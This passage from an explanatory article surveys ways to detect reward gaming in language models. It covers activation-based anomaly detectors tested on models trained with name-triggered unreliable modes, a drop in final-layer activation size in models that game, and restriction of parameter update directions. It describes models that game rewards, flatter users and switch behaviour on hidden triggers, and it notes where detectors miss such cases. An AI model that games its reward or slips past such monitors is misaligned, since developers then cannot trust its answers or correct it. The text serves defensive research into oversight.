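The best detector had an average AUROC of 93.6% on Mistral 7B but only 79.1% on Llama 3.1 8B. It also used the unlabelled test questions to learn how they differed from the trusted ones, so it couldn't catch the first anomaly as it happened. Among detectors that learned only from trusted examples, the best average on Mistral was 87.1%, according to a separate account by EleutherAI, the research group that ran the project.

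These averages combine very different results across tasks. On Mistral, the best detector was almost perfect on most datasets, but it had trouble with science questions, sentiment and judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. On Llama, every detector averaged below 80% AUROC on tasks other than arithmetic, and many performed close to chance. Johnston and colleagues also found that tasks that were hard for one detector were usually hard for the others, so combining detectors might not help much.

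The unreliable rule gives the right answer on some questions, so the model's answer can be the same in both modes, and a comparison of outputs would miss the difference. The best detector on Mistral still had an AUROC of 92.6% on these questions, because it used the model's activations and not only its answer. A policy that reaches acceptable answers by an unreliable method might be detectable in the same way.

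However, the researchers deliberately trained the two modes into the models and triggered them with names, so the experiment doesn't test whether gaming that develops during reinforcement learning has such a clear internal signature. The detector also needs examples in which developers know the model is behaving well, and its performance depends on how well those examples represent the situations it will face later.

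### Comparing a model's insides with an earlier version

A model's internal activations can also be compared with those of the reference model. Wang and colleagues track the size of the activations in the network's final layer during training. When a model starts gaming, this size drops sharply relative to the reference model. The proposed explanation is that the model is ignoring the user's prompt and falling back on a template that scores well. This measurement takes little extra compute because the network already produces these activations. However, flattery tailored to what each user said might not cause the same drop.

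In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked how the main directions of change in a network's parameters shifted during training. The directions shifted substantially more in runs with reward gaming than in clean runs.

They used this finding to restrict training to directions from a clean reference. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, this delayed the use of shortcuts and better preserved task performance. Like the other methods, it requires something the developers already trust, in this case a set of training directions they know to be free of gaming.
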